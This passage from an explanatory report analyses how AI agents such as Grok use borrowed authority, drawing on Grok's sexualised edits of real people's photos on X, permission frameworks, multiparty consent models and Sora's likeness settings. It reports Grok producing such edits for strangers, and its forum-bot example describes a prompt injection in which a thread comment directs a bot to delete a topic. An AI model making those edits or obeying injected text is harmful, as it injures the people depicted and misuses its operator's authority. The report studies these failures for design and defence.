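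The confirmed cases make up 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%. The range reflects uncertainty about consent, not sampling error. Even the lower figure may include cases where a friend had given the user permission, and it may leave out cases where the user lied about being the person in the photograph.

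To test the model, three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.725 and 0.736 on the two questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their disagreements were often about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person. Measured against the majority label, the model caught about 98% of the true cases but raised many false alarms.

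Fontana and colleagues' inference that the model missed few cases is less certain than it looks. In a sample this small, a 98% success rate corresponds to about one missed case among the 100 conversations that the model had not flagged. If one in a hundred of the 47,398 unflagged conversations in the full collection was also a missed case, the researchers failed to count some 470 cases, and the true share was closer to 4%. But a single missed case is weak evidence for that number, and the annotator may also have confirmed cases that colleagues would have rejected.

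The abuse continued throughout the five weeks. On most days the share was in the low single digits, but it passed 4% on several days and 6% on one. Of the 19,998 users who asked Grok for an image, 839 had at least one confirmed case. Of these, 669 had only one, while the 170 repeat users accounted for 56.2% of the cases and the nine most active for 20.3%. X could have prevented many of these images by acting on repeat requests, although users with a single case would have been harder to stop that way.

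In 60.4% of the confirmed cases, users asked Grok to make clothing more revealing. They requested sexualised outfits in 54.1% and asked it to remove clothing or increase nudity in 42.2%. Only 5.2% included a specific request to replace clothes with swimwear, which X had singled out in January. Three quarters of the cases combined two or more kinds of change.

This makes filtering by keyword difficult. Whether a request to change somebody's clothes or pose is harmless depends on the photograph, any second picture the user supplies and what Grok has already done to the image. Fontana and colleagues recommend that platforms check the whole conversation, including the finished image, before the agent posts anything.

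In 85.9% of the cases the user targeted one person, and 80.9% of the targets appeared to be women. Content creators made up 25.1% of targets, celebrities 23.9% and private individuals 22.7%. The figures for single targets and for women are reliable, because the model counted targets correctly in 96% of the conversations that the researchers checked and judged gender presentation correctly in 99.5%.

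The model's labels for people's public roles were right only 52% of the time. It often confused private individuals with content creators, and human annotators also struggled to tell them apart. Fontana and colleagues consider 22.7% a conservative estimate of the share of private individuals, since some people in other categories may also have been private individuals. But the model could also have labelled little-known creators as private individuals. The study shows that people without a public profile were among the targets, though their exact share is uncertain.

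### Why 3% and 65% cannot be compared directly

The CCDH's figure of 65% for January and the Delft researchers' figure of about 3% for February and March measure different things, so the drop doesn't show that X had nearly solved the problem. If a user asked Grok for a realistic picture of an imaginary woman in a swimsuit on a beach, the CCDH would have counted the result as sexualised. The Delft researchers would have excluded it, because it shows no real person and the user had not asked for a sexualised picture of one.

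The CCDH also calculated a share of images, while Fontana and colleagues calculated a share of conversations in which Grok made an image. The CCDH used an AI tool to determine what counted. The Delft figure includes only cases that a model flagged and a person confirmed, and more than a thousand flagged cases failed that check. The Delft collection also began after both January restrictions, when X said that only subscribers could use the @grok route. The researchers have no comparable earlier data and say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell.

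But the number of abusive images almost certainly fell. The confirmed cases make up about 0.075% of conversations in the Delft sample. If Grok was still answering some 13,000 calls an hour, as it had the previous autumn, that rate would mean roughly 230 cases a day. The CCDH's January estimate averages more than 270,000 images a day. Even if only one in a hundred of those was an edit of an unwilling person's photograph, the daily number in January would have been more than ten times as high.

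### The March switch and later changes

In March 2026, users of X's iPhone app noticed an unannounced option to "block modifications by Grok" in the menu for uploading pictures. Social Media Today, a trade news site, reported it first.

In *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos*, written for The Verge, Weatherbed tested the switch by posting a protected picture and trying to edit it from other accounts. Tagging @grok no longer worked, even for a paying subscriber, but the menu option for editing an image with Grok still did, even from a free account. The switch did not appear when Weatherbed uploaded pictures through X's website. It was also unavailable for pictures already posted, so it could not have protected the photographs that users altered in January.

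The switch fails because X put the permission check on one route to the picture instead of on the picture itself. This breaks the rule security engineers call complete mediation, which requires every route to a resource to pass the same permission check. The switch also gives the choice to whoever uploads the picture, which helps someone in Yukari's position, who posts a photograph of herself, but not a woman whose picture a stranger uploads.

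X and xAI later added more editing tools. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* reported that on 7 April X announced a photo editor in the window where users write posts. Before publishing a picture, users can describe a change for Grok to make or blur part of the picture themselves. In August, xAI brought more precise image editing to Grok's website and iPhone app, according to iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026).

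Sexual deepfakes were still available outside @grok. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June Wired found dozens on Grok's website, showing celebrities and a member of the US Congress. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that some became unavailable after Wired asked about them. Canada's privacy commissioner, whose investigation was one of several, had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

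## Working out whose authority the agent uses

When a stranger had Grok edit a photograph on X, one reply had several effects, and the stranger had the right to bring about only some of them. The agent's credentials do not help to separate these, because Grok posts from the same account whoever has called it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argue that designers should ask not only which credential an agent uses but also "whose authority is exercised, for what task". A designer or auditor can answer that for a single action in four steps:

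1. List every effect of the action, including those the invoker did not ask for.
2. Name the right that each effect needs, as an operation on a resource (such as posting from a particular account).
3. For each party, mark whether they could bring about the effect without the agent, and whether anyone has allowed them to.
4. Pick out the effects that the invoker could not or may not bring about alone, and find out who supplied the right.

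The words "without the agent" matter in step 3. With the agent's help, a stranger can do anything the agent will agree to do.

### One photo edit

Suppose that in early January 2026 a photographer posts a portrait of a dancer on X, and a stranger replies "@grok put her in a bikini". Grok posts the altered picture in the thread. The table treats X and Grok's maker, xAI, as one operator.

| Effect | Invoker (stranger) | Operator | Content owner (photographer) | Depicted person (dancer) |
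|---|---|---|---|---|
| View the portrait | Yes, the post is public | Yes | Yes | Yes, like anyone else |
| Copy it | Able to; allowed only through X's own tools | Yes, under the photographer's licence to X | Yes | Same as the stranger |
| Alter it | Able to in any image editor; has nobody's permission | Picture: yes, under the licence. Likeness: only on the photographer's word | Picture: yes. Likeness: only if the dancer agrees | Has the strongest claim over her likeness, but X has no record of it |
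| Publish the result as @grok in the photographer's thread | No, can reply only from their own account | Yes | No | No |
| Spend the operator's computing power | Only as much as the operator offers | Yes | Same as the stranger | Same as the stranger |

In the rows for copying and altering, what the stranger can do differs from what the stranger is allowed to do. X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) includes terms that require anyone reproducing or modifying content on the site to use the interfaces X provides. Grok's editing tool is one of those interfaces, so any permission X may have given the stranger to alter the portrait covers only edits made through Grok.

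The row for altering also covers two resources, the picture and the dancer's likeness. The photographer may crop or recolour the portrait freely, but owning the picture does not entitle him to make the dancer appear undressed. Software with a single "edit image" permission cannot allow one kind of edit and forbid the other. Ownership of the picture can also be divided. For example, Julie Yukari posted a photograph of herself that her fiancé had taken, and strangers then had Grok alter it.

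Only the operator can publish as @grok. The stranger could have attached an altered picture to a reply, but it would have appeared under their own name. If the stranger uses the private Grok app instead, the publishing row of the table no longer applies, but the altering row still does.

### The users' licence and the compiler's licence

The operator's right to copy and alter the portrait comes from a licence that every user grants by posting. *Content License Including AI Training*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, gives X's wording as of 9 October 2026. Users allow X to "adapt, modify, publish" what they post, "for any purpose", and to sublicense these rights. The same phrases appear in the terms that X Corp. filed with California in 2025, so they predate the surge in image edits.

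Tymshare's compiler had a similarly broad right. Its "home files license" covered a whole directory, although the compiler needed it only to write statistics. Hardy called the license's use on the billing file an "unintended application of the compiler's authority".

The users' licence also began with a modest purpose. In its 2016 terms, Twitter (now X) listed most of the same verbs but did not include the words "for any purpose". It added a tip explaining that the licence let the company make tweets available to the rest of the world and let others do the same. Twitter said it might modify posts to suit particular networks, devices and media. A user who read that in 2016 would have expected changes such as smaller thumbnails, and had no reason to expect that strangers would have the company's software redraw the people in the user's photographs.

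In both cases, someone granted a blanket right in advance, and it did little harm until strangers could choose its target. At Tymshare, the compiler's code was sound until the staff added the licence, whereas on X the licence came before the editing tool. The tool had reached phones by April 2025, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok*, an article on a blog about social media.

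The comparison is weaker when it comes to purpose. *DelegateGuard* describes a confused deputy as an agent that exercises authority on behalf of "another party or purpose". If users have licensed their posts for any purpose, X can hardly be acting outside the licence's purpose. The stranger could still count as another party, but X's right to sublicense may cover strangers too. The Roboin article explains that X needs this right so that ordinary users can repost and embed one another's posts. It argues that if the right also applies to Grok's editing tool, users have indirectly permitted one another to edit their pictures. The article still advises against editing other users' pictures.

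X's developer agreement gives outside developers a much narrower right, allowing them to modify content from the site "only to format it for display". A developer who used that access to build a rival bot that edits posts as Grok does would break the agreement. X has therefore kept the general right to alter posts for itself, and it exercises that right through Grok when strangers ask.

The two licences also work differently. Tymshare's operating system checked for the home files licence whenever the compiler tried to open a file in the directory, and without it the attack would have failed. X's licence is a contract clause that affects whether X has wronged the photographer. Grok's image tool would work equally well on an unlicensed picture, so deleting the word "modify" from the terms would not have prevented any edits.

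Tymshare was also licensing access to its own files, whereas the photographer licenses a picture of somebody else. X covers this with a warranty, a promise the other side can enforce. According to ConductAtlas' *User Warranty of Rights to Posted Content* (2026), X's users promise they have all the "consents, permissions" and other rights they need for what they post. The site counts clauses of this type on 249 of the 343 platforms it covers. If the photographer never asked the dancer, X may have a claim against him, but his broken promise doesn't help her.

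SpaceXSI, which now offers Grok's own app and website, addresses likeness explicitly in its *Terms of Service* (2026). Users grant the company rights over any person's image, likeness or voice in the material they supply, and promise that they have obtained that person's consent. A stranger who uploads the dancer's portrait would therefore be the one asserting that she had consented. These terms do not apply to Grok on X, where X's own terms apply.

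### Was Grok a confused deputy?

There is a good case that it was not. The portrait was public, and the stranger could have saved it and edited it with other software. X and xAI had also built Grok to alter other people's pictures on request, and Musk had advertised the feature, so Grok was working as designed and nobody had tricked it.

X's public position fits this explanation. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reports that Musk and X's official account warned in January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On that view, Grok is a tool and the edit is the stranger's own act. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) goes further by making users responsible for features that perform "autonomous actions on your behalf".

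But responsibility for an act is different from authority to perform it. A company can agree with its users on who takes the blame, subject to what the courts will accept, but that agreement does not enable the stranger to post as @grok. The argument that the stranger could have edited the picture elsewhere addresses the table's row on altering, but not its row on publishing.

Publishing meets all four of Gallo's conditions for a confused deputy, and the stranger could not rely on the photographer's licence, which was granted to X. But every harmless answer Grok posts also meets those conditions, so the judgement depends on whether the operator meant its account to be used for this kind of request.

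In early January, X and xAI clearly meant to let strangers have Grok post edits of other people's photographs. It is harder to tell whether they meant to allow edits that put people in bikinis, although Musk had shared a Grok-made picture of himself in one. X banned bikini edits on 14 January. Any that Grok posted after that used the operator's account for something the operator had forbidden, which is much closer to what happened at Tymshare.

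The same edit would have been as bad for the dancer on 13 January as on 15 January, but whether the agent was a "confused deputy" depends on the operator's wishes rather than the dancer's.

Another reading is that X's records lacked the information Grok needed. X kept track of who owned an account, whether a post was public and who had blocked whom, but not whether a person in a picture had agreed to have it altered. If Grok's software had checked the stranger's permissions before editing the woman's portrait, it would have found only that the stranger was allowed to see it.

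Capabilities alone would not have solved this. Anyone who can read a picture can make an altered copy of it, so a capability to read the portrait would have been enough to make one. The designers would first have had to decide that altering someone's likeness requires a separate capability, and then decide who could grant it.

Users tried to make up for the missing record themselves. The December Roboin article found that they could only ask others, for instance in their profiles, not to edit their pictures. PetaPixel reported that some suggested uploading pictures as GIFs, which kept the edit button from appearing but reduced the quality. The switch that X added in March recorded a refusal, but only the uploader's, and it blocked only one route to editing.

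Odanga Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, has proposed a "right not to be generated". This right would belong to the dancer no matter who posted the portrait, unlike a switch that only the uploader controls. A platform would still have to identify her as the person in the picture.

The missing record contributed more to the harm than the borrowed account did. If X had stopped all strangers from using the @grok account, fewer of them would probably have made and posted such pictures, but the dancer would have had no more say over her likeness than before.

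### A formal framework and the absent owner

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, published in March 2026, provides a mathematical notation for this kind of analysis. It represents permissions as a graph G = (S, R). S is a set of "sources", which include users, files, tools, databases and the agent itself. R is a set of ordered pairs of sources, and (s₁, s₂) is in R if s₁ has permission to "access or influence" s₂. For example, R contains (user A, A's calendar) but not (user A, B's calendar).

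A confused deputy occurs when an agent reaches a target at the request of a logged-in user and

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R, but (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R.

In the framework's example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and the target is the personnel database. The agent wrongly uses its own permissions instead of the employee's. If someone in R with access to the database types the same request, there is no violation. A filter that looked only for the word "salaries" could not distinguish the two requests.

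The confused deputy is one of several violations in the framework, which counts an action as secure only if it meets four conditions:

- The agent may pursue the user's task, and is still pursuing it.
- The action serves that task.
- The instructions behind the action came from logged-in sources, or the action serves the task anyway.
- For every piece of information in the action, R permits the flow from its source to its destination.

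A cooking assistant may have permission to read its user's medical records, but if the user asks only for recipe ideas, reading them does not serve the task. Under the framework's conditions, reading them anyway is misuse rather than a confused deputy, because the agent has not exceeded the user's own permissions.

The condition on instructions is redundant, because any action that serves the task meets it, and the previous condition already requires actions to serve the task. The framework nevertheless classes the confused deputy as a breach of the condition on instructions, even though the employee in the salary example is logged in. The example breaches the condition on flows, because the query goes from the employee to the database and R does not contain that pair. To detect the breach, an implementer would have to trace the query back to the employee, since the agent worded the query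 itself and is allowed to use the database.

The dancer's portrait shows a different gap in the framework. Because the post is public, R contains the pair (stranger, portrait), so by the framework's definition there is no confused deputy. R cannot show that the stranger may view the portrait but not alter it, because it has one unlabelled relation for every kind of access. Removing the pair would forbid viewing as well. Gallo's privileges avoid this problem by naming the operation, so the stranger can hold (view, portrait) without holding (alter, portrait).

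Labels would still not give the dancer a part in the decision. An implementer could add her to S, since users count as sources, but the conditions concern the person who gave the instructions and the places that information comes from and goes to. She gave no instruction, supplied no input and receives no output, so no condition depends on what she wants. R can record that the portrait is the photographer's, but no condition depends on what he has allowed others to do with it.

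The framework could otherwise block the edit only by excluding it from the list of tasks the agent may pursue. Developers set that list mainly through safety training, and a task outside it is forbidden in every context. Excluding bikini edits would therefore also stop the dancer from requesting one of herself. The framework's central claim is that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorised it, but it has no way to represent the dancer's authorisation, which is the one that matters here.

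The framework's stated scope is one agent acting for one authenticated user, and it leaves open how an agent should act for several principals with different permissions. Extending it to several principals would help if two members of a group chat gave the agent conflicting orders. But the dancer has given no orders, so protecting her would require an additional condition, such as that everyone whose likeness an action alters has agreed to that alteration.

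Surapani and colleagues come closer to including the dancer. They arrange principals in five layers, from people at the top through operators and agents down to tools. The top layer contains "human users or data subjects", whose request, data or consent starts or limits the work, and every action should be traceable to one of them. The stranger and the dancer are both in that layer, so an auditor could trace the edit to the stranger and approve it even though the dancer had not consented. Separating the people who make requests from the people whose data the agent uses would fix this without changing the other four layers.

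### Three failures that need different repairs

A forum bot is a clearer case of borrowed authority than Grok. Suppose a newcomer gets the bot to edit another member's post. The forum already has a record that the newcomer may not edit that post, so the software only has to check that record. This check would not help the dancer, and it also fails if the agent takes an instruction from someone who never called it.

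| Failure | Example | Result of checking the invoker's rights | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right borrowed from the deputy | A newcomer has a forum bot edit another member's post | The newcomer lacks the right, so the edit fails | Use the invoker's rights for the request in place of the bot's |
| A right never recorded | A stranger has Grok undress a dancer | There is nothing to look up, so the edit goes ahead | Decide who can give the right and record their answer, then check it |
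| An instruction that came from no principal | A moderator asks the bot to summarise a thread, and a comment in it tells the bot to delete the topic | The moderator may delete topics, so the deletion goes ahead | Limit the bot to what the moderator asked for |

The person who wrote that comment did not call the bot, and the moderator did not authorise them to direct it. For this request, their comment is therefore part of the material, even if they are a member of the forum.

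Researchers disagree on whether to call this last failure a confused deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term for this case, where injected text turns a legitimate agent to an attacker's ends: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani and colleagues also treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content acts with the user's authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* treats the two as separate problems. The wider usage is defensible, since the comment's author does use the moderator's right to delete. But a designer who treats prompt injection and the confused deputy as one problem may check the invoker's rights and believe the bot is safe, when the comment can still make it delete the topic.

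A designer also cannot rely on the model to notice when someone is using the agent to do something they lack permission to do themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure between two agents, one of which lacks a permission and asks the other to act for it. The second agent tends to accept the request as legitimate, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. An agent tends to trust a newcomer who mentions it for the same reason.

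Blocking every instruction in a thread would be too crude a defence against injected text, because the user may want some of those instructions followed. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe on a website, the agent should use the oven temperature given there even though a stranger wrote it. The March framework allows an agent to follow such instructions when they serve the task the user set. A moderator who tells the bot to carry out the suggestion in the latest comment has adopted that suggestion. The bot still has to work out how far the moderator's request extends, and knowing who wrote each sentence will only partly answer that.

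One incident can involve more than one of these failures. The edit of the dancer's portrait was published through a borrowed account, and it relied on a right to alter her likeness that nobody had recorded.

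## Deciding whose consent an action needs

Before a platform can record permission to alter someone's likeness, its designers must decide who can give it. The uploader, the copyright holder and the people in a photograph may be different parties, and they may disagree. Social networks have usually let the uploader decide for everyone. *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (2015) called this "a massive and serious problem" when the main question was still who could see a picture.

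Suppose Leila uploads a photograph that Marc took of Nina and Omar. A stranger tags an agent under it and asks the agent to do something with the picture. Leila, Marc and Nina would allow any use of the picture, but Omar refuses them all. Computer scientists worked on disputes like this long before summonable agents existed, and their systems would treat Omar's refusal in very different ways.

### Control by the source

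US intelligence agencies mark some documents ORCON, short for originator control, and recipients need the originator's approval to pass them on. McCollum, Messing and Notargiacomo (1990) proposed a similar rule for computers, because ordinary access controls could let a recipient share data without the owner's agreement. Park and Sandhu (2002), in *Originator Control in Usage Control*, extended the idea to files that leave the originator's system. The rule also covers any new file that includes the original, so a collage containing the party photograph would stay under the originator's control.

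Park and Sandhu distinguish the owner of a file, who created it and can change its permissions, from the originator, who is responsible for its contents. If Leila made the collage, she would own it, but the originator of the photograph would still decide who could receive that part. The originator might be Marc, who took the picture, or Leila, who released it, but not Omar, who only appears in it.

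Under originator control, silence counts as a refusal, which would help people who never hear about a request. But outside a closed system, it depends on trusted software on each recipient's device, and pictures on a public social network don't have that protection.

### Labels that carry every refusal

Myers and Liskov (2000), in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, allow several people to control the same data. Each piece of data carries a label made up of policies, and each policy names an owner and the readers that owner accepts. The label on the party photograph might be:

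{Leila: everyone; Marc: everyone; Nina: everyone; Omar: Omar's friends}

A reader has to satisfy every policy, so only Omar's friends may see the picture. Leila can relax her own policy but not Omar's. When a program combines data with labels L₁ and L₂, the result carries the policies of both:

L₁ ⊔ L₂ = L₁ ∪ L₂

In Myers and Liskov's main example, Bob gives his tax data to a program called WebTax, which also uses a secret database belonging to a firm called Preparer. The intermediate results carry the label {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}. Nobody can read them, because Bob's policy allows only Bob and Preparer's policy allows only Preparer. WebTax runs with Preparer's authority, so it can remove Preparer's policy from the finished tax form and let Bob read it, but it cannot remove Bob's policy to send his data to someone else.

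An agent that followed these rules could not show strangers an altered party photograph, because the new picture would inherit Omar's policy. But the model treats anyone without a policy in the label as if they had accepted every reader, even if Omar has no policy there because he does not know that the photograph exists. The labels also restrict only who may read the data, so they cannot express that Omar is happy for strangers to see the picture but does not want it altered.

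### Putting it to a vote

Requiring everyone's agreement can also block sharing that hardly anyone minds. In *Multiparty Access Control for Online Social Networks*, Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen (2013) imagine a photograph controlled by four people, each of whom wants their own friends to see it. Three of them have many friends in common, but the fourth, Dave, shares no friends with the others and cares little about the picture's privacy. If all four must approve each viewer, nobody can see it.

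Hu and colleagues therefore propose a vote among the person whose page holds the picture, anyone who posted it to somebody else's page, and anyone tagged in it. Each voter permits or refuses the request and rates the picture's sensitivity from 0 to 1. The system allows access when the share of voters who permit it is greater than the average sensitivity rating.

At the party, Leila would have a vote, as would Nina and Omar if someone had tagged them. Marc would not, because he took the picture but did not post it. If Leila and Nina are in favour and Omar is against, D is about 0.67. If Omar rates the sensitivity at 1 and the others rate it at 0.25, S is 0.5 and Omar loses. He wins only if Leila and Nina give an average rating of at least 0.5, so his protection depends on how seriously they take the matter.

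The owner can instead choose a simpler rule, such as a majority, unanimity or the owner's decision alone. Hu and colleagues describe the majority rule as needing more votes for than against, but their formula also permits access on a tie. If the photograph showed only Omar, his vote against access would always tie with Leila's vote for it, and access would be permitted.

Thirty-five people tested a prototype on Facebook and rated it much more highly than Facebook's own controls. This suggests that people want control over what others upload, although the sample was small and the participants had first watched a video explaining the idea. A public platform would also have to deal with strangers who tag themselves in a picture to gain votes. The prototype lets the owner remove suspicious voters, which gives the final decision back to the uploader.

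### The same refusal, three kinds of action

Hu and colleagues' voting method decides only who may view a picture, but an agent can also describe the picture, crop it or alter someone's body in it. In the table, all four people have a vote, and Omar is still the only one who refuses.

| Request | Any one may permit | Majority | All must permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture for a blind reader | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Omar can stop a blind reader from learning what sighted readers can see |
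| Crop Omar out | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Omar can prevent his own removal |
| Undress Omar | Goes ahead on Leila's word | Goes ahead by three votes to one | Omar's refusal stops it |
| Change Nina's dress, as she wishes | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Omar can stop a change to Nina alone |

Requiring unanimity gives an absurd result in every row except the one about undressing Omar, where the other two rules give indefensible results. Requiring a two-thirds majority would not help, because three quarters of the voters are in favour.

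A better approach is to decide separately whose agreement each action needs. Describing what is plainly visible in a public picture needs nobody's agreement. Leila and Marc, who have rights in the picture, can decide on cropping, though a crop that makes an innocent scene look compromising needs more care. Altering Omar's body in the picture needs his own agreement, however many other people agree. If the stranger wants the picture to show Nina and Omar kissing, both have to agree.

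*Towards PII-based multiparty access control for photo sharing in Online Social Networks* (Vishwamitra, Li and colleagues, 2017) criticises existing settings for favouring the content owner and for giving people no control over the parts of a photograph that relate to them. Under its approach, Omar would control his own part of the picture and Nina would control hers.

Consent can also come with terms. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu (2004) add obligations, which someone must fulfil before or during use, and conditions, which concern the surrounding system. They also allow checks to continue during use. Omar could agree to cartoon versions of himself if the agent notifies him of each one, and withdraw permission halfway through a series. Park and Sandhu call someone in his position an "identifiee", the person whom the data describes and who has rights over it. They leave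 decisions shared between several parties outside the model.

### When consent is the wrong test

These systems can enforce a list of the people who must agree to an action, but they do not supply the list. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to draw it up. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that information should move according to the norms of the setting it belongs to, such as medicine or friendship. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it moves, which she calls the "transmission principle".

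Consent is one of several transmission principles, which also include confidentiality, legal compulsion and reciprocity. A doctor may have to report an infectious disease even if the patient objects, because reporting serves the purposes of health care. When a new practice breaks an established norm, Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the norm, then weighs the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

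If an agent tells a stranger that the party photograph shows two people by a window, it passes on information that Leila has already made public. If it adds Omar's surname and employer, the sender and recipient are the same but the type of information has changed. Omar may have good reason to object to the second answer but not to the first.

The theory fits altered pictures less well. A fake nude of Omar reveals nothing true about his body, so it is hard to say what information has flowed. Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded that the theory needs a further parameter for how people use information, which would cover this case more naturally.

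*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that a theory built on norms gives no grounds for criticizing practices that have become normal. Its example is deepfake pornography made from videos that people posted of themselves. The objection is partly right, but a norm of posting videos does not create a norm of altering them, and Nissenbaum's later version of the theory includes a way to evaluate the norms themselves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises a more practical difficulty, arguing that designers may struggle to identify the relevant contexts and norms in advance. For example, one reader may see a thread on X as a family announcement, while another sees it as a political argument.

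*PrivacyFlow* (2026) has the agent make this judgement itself. The agent labels each planned flow with details based on Nissenbaum's parameters, simulates what the recipient could do with the information, and reaches a verdict before acting. But it cannot see whom people have agreed to share a fact with, so it has to guess. Guessing may be good enough for choosing what to leave out of a reply, but guessing that Omar would not mind does not replace asking him.

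### What silence means

Most people never change a setting, and many people in photographs have no account on the site, so the default applies in most cases. If editing is off until Omar permits it, he is protected without doing anything, whereas if it is on until he refuses, he has to know about the photograph, the agent and the setting before he can protect himself.

An off-by-default rule can protect people who have never used a platform without requiring it to recognise every face. The agent only has to detect that a request would alter a real person's body and that nobody has recorded permission. Identity matters when someone claims that permission exists. Under an on-by-default rule, the platform has to work out that the man in the picture is the Omar who refused.

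Designers have to choose between settings for each item and settings for a whole account. If people must refuse item by item, they have to find every picture of themselves, while permission for a whole account may cover uses they never imagined. It makes sense to let people refuse for a whole account at once but give permission only for specific items. The switch that X introduced in March 2026 instead required the uploader to refuse separately for each new picture.

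### Sora's consent settings

OpenAI built a more ambitious version into Sora, its app for making and sharing short AI videos, released in September 2025. To let Sora use their face, people had to make a "cameo" by following instructions that confirmed their identity. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that Sora notified people when someone used their cameo, and that they could approve the use or delete the video.

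Sora had opposite defaults for faces and for fictional characters. Newsio's *OpenAI's latest Sora video generator needs approval before creating individuals* (2025) reported that the app would not generate any individual without a verified cameo, but could show copyrighted characters unless their owners objected. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reported that OpenAI would not let a studio opt out all its works at once, so owners had to report individual violations. After days of videos showing characters such as "Nazi SpongeBob" and a criminal Pikachu, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a change of course, according to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*, but the default for faces stayed the same.

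People could keep their cameo to themselves or open it to people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. But 9to5Mac reported that once people had granted access, they had almost no control over what others made, and others could make their likeness voice political views they opposed. OpenAI soon let people add written instructions, described on its page *Characters*, to rule out political or violent content, for example.

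The journalist Katie Notopoulos opened her Sora cameo to everyone and found that a stranger had made a video showing her as pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only such videos, and she recognised them as fetish content. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, thought the problem looked intractable because no filter could anticipate every fetish. A picture of a pregnant woman is harmless in most settings, so Notopoulos could have forbidden this use only if she had thought of it in advance. Reviewing each video before publication would have let her catch it, but would have taken her much more work.

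OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after a celebrity video company called Cameo sued over the name. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could also make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content limits to these videos than to characters, but it relied on the uploader's word, as X does, and did not require the people shown to confirm their consent themselves.

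People who had died could not record a cameo. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI cracked down on videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson only after protests from family estates and an actors' union. A consent system for likenesses therefore needs a rule about who, if anyone, can give or refuse consent for people who cannot do so themselves.

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026 and shut the app on 26 April, ending the experiment after seven months. The company wanted the resources for more profitable work, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, so the closure is not evidence that consent settings had failed. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reported civil society groups' complaints that the closure left people without redress for lasting harms. A setting inside an app can't recall videos that users have already copied elsewhere.

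### Fact-checking and satire

People could misuse a veto over agents. A politician who posts a false claim could stop readers from having an agent check it underneath. A company could block translations of an embarrassing statement, and anyone could block criticism or jokes. On X, such a veto would mainly block ordinary questions, since more than half the prompts to Grok in the spring of 2025 asked for context or verification.

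If a poster can veto the agent, readers can still check a claim and reply themselves, but many people call the agent because they cannot do the checking. A platform could let posters keep the agent's replies out of their threads while leaving others free to ask about the post elsewhere. This would spare a grieving family a stream of jokes beneath a death announcement. It would also hide corrections from the readers most likely to have seen a false claim, so it is a poor rule for politicians' posts.

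A more promising compromise is to let agents read and comment without consent but require consent to alter a person's likeness. Fact-checking, translation and criticism could then continue. The restriction would also affect few requests, at least on X, where few conversations with Grok produce an image. It would still allow some unkind uses. One user, for example, had Grok translate condolences in the voice of Snoop Dogg. This changed someone's words but nobody's likeness, and readers could compare the result with the original post above it.

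Political caricature is a harder case because cartoonists alter politicians' bodies to make a point, and nobody expects them to ask first. Sora blocked depictions of public figures who had not opted in, which would have stopped caricatures as well as flattering fakes. An exception could allow non-sexual pictures that comment on a public figure's public conduct, if viewers would not mistake them for photographs. It would allow a drawing of a finance minister as a leaking bucket, but not a realistic picture of the minister taking a bribe.

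Such an exception depends on judgements that software makes badly. The AI model in the Delft study, for example, often could not tell private individuals from content creators. Wrongly refusing a caricature also does less harm than wrongly publishing a sexual fake of a private person. The user can draw the caricature or use another tool, but people may copy the fake before anyone can remove it. For likenesses, then, an agent that cannot tell whether the exception applies should refuse, even though this will block some legitimate satire.

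The compromise is too permissive about summaries that profile a person. Suppose a stranger asks an agent to read five years of a woman's public posts and say where she lives, when she is alone and whether she has been ill. The compromise would allow this, because the agent only reads and comments, and every post was already public. Nissenbaum retells the legal scholar Ruth Gavison's story of a party where a priest mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted to murder. Another guest then greets the priest and says he was the first to confess to him. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer, but anyone who hears both can work out who he is.

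*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that an assessment of privacy harm has to consider whether someone later draws inferences from information or moves it into another setting. An agent can cause harm through inference even if it leaves out the sensitive fact. *PrivacyFlow* lists cases in which an agent gives enough context for a recipient with some prior knowledge to deduce it.

Requiring consent for every profile would be too strict, because reporters and voters need to compile what politicians have said and done. Nissenbaum notes that people expect to know how their representatives vote, while their own votes stay secret. An agent can summarize a senator's statements on housing without the senator's permission, but it needs a private person's consent to list the places where she spends her evenings, even if she posted every one of them herself. Both requests may be worded the same way ("what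 do this account's posts tell us?"), so the agent has to consider who the person is and what information the answer would compile.

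## Deciding who may start an agent in a code repository

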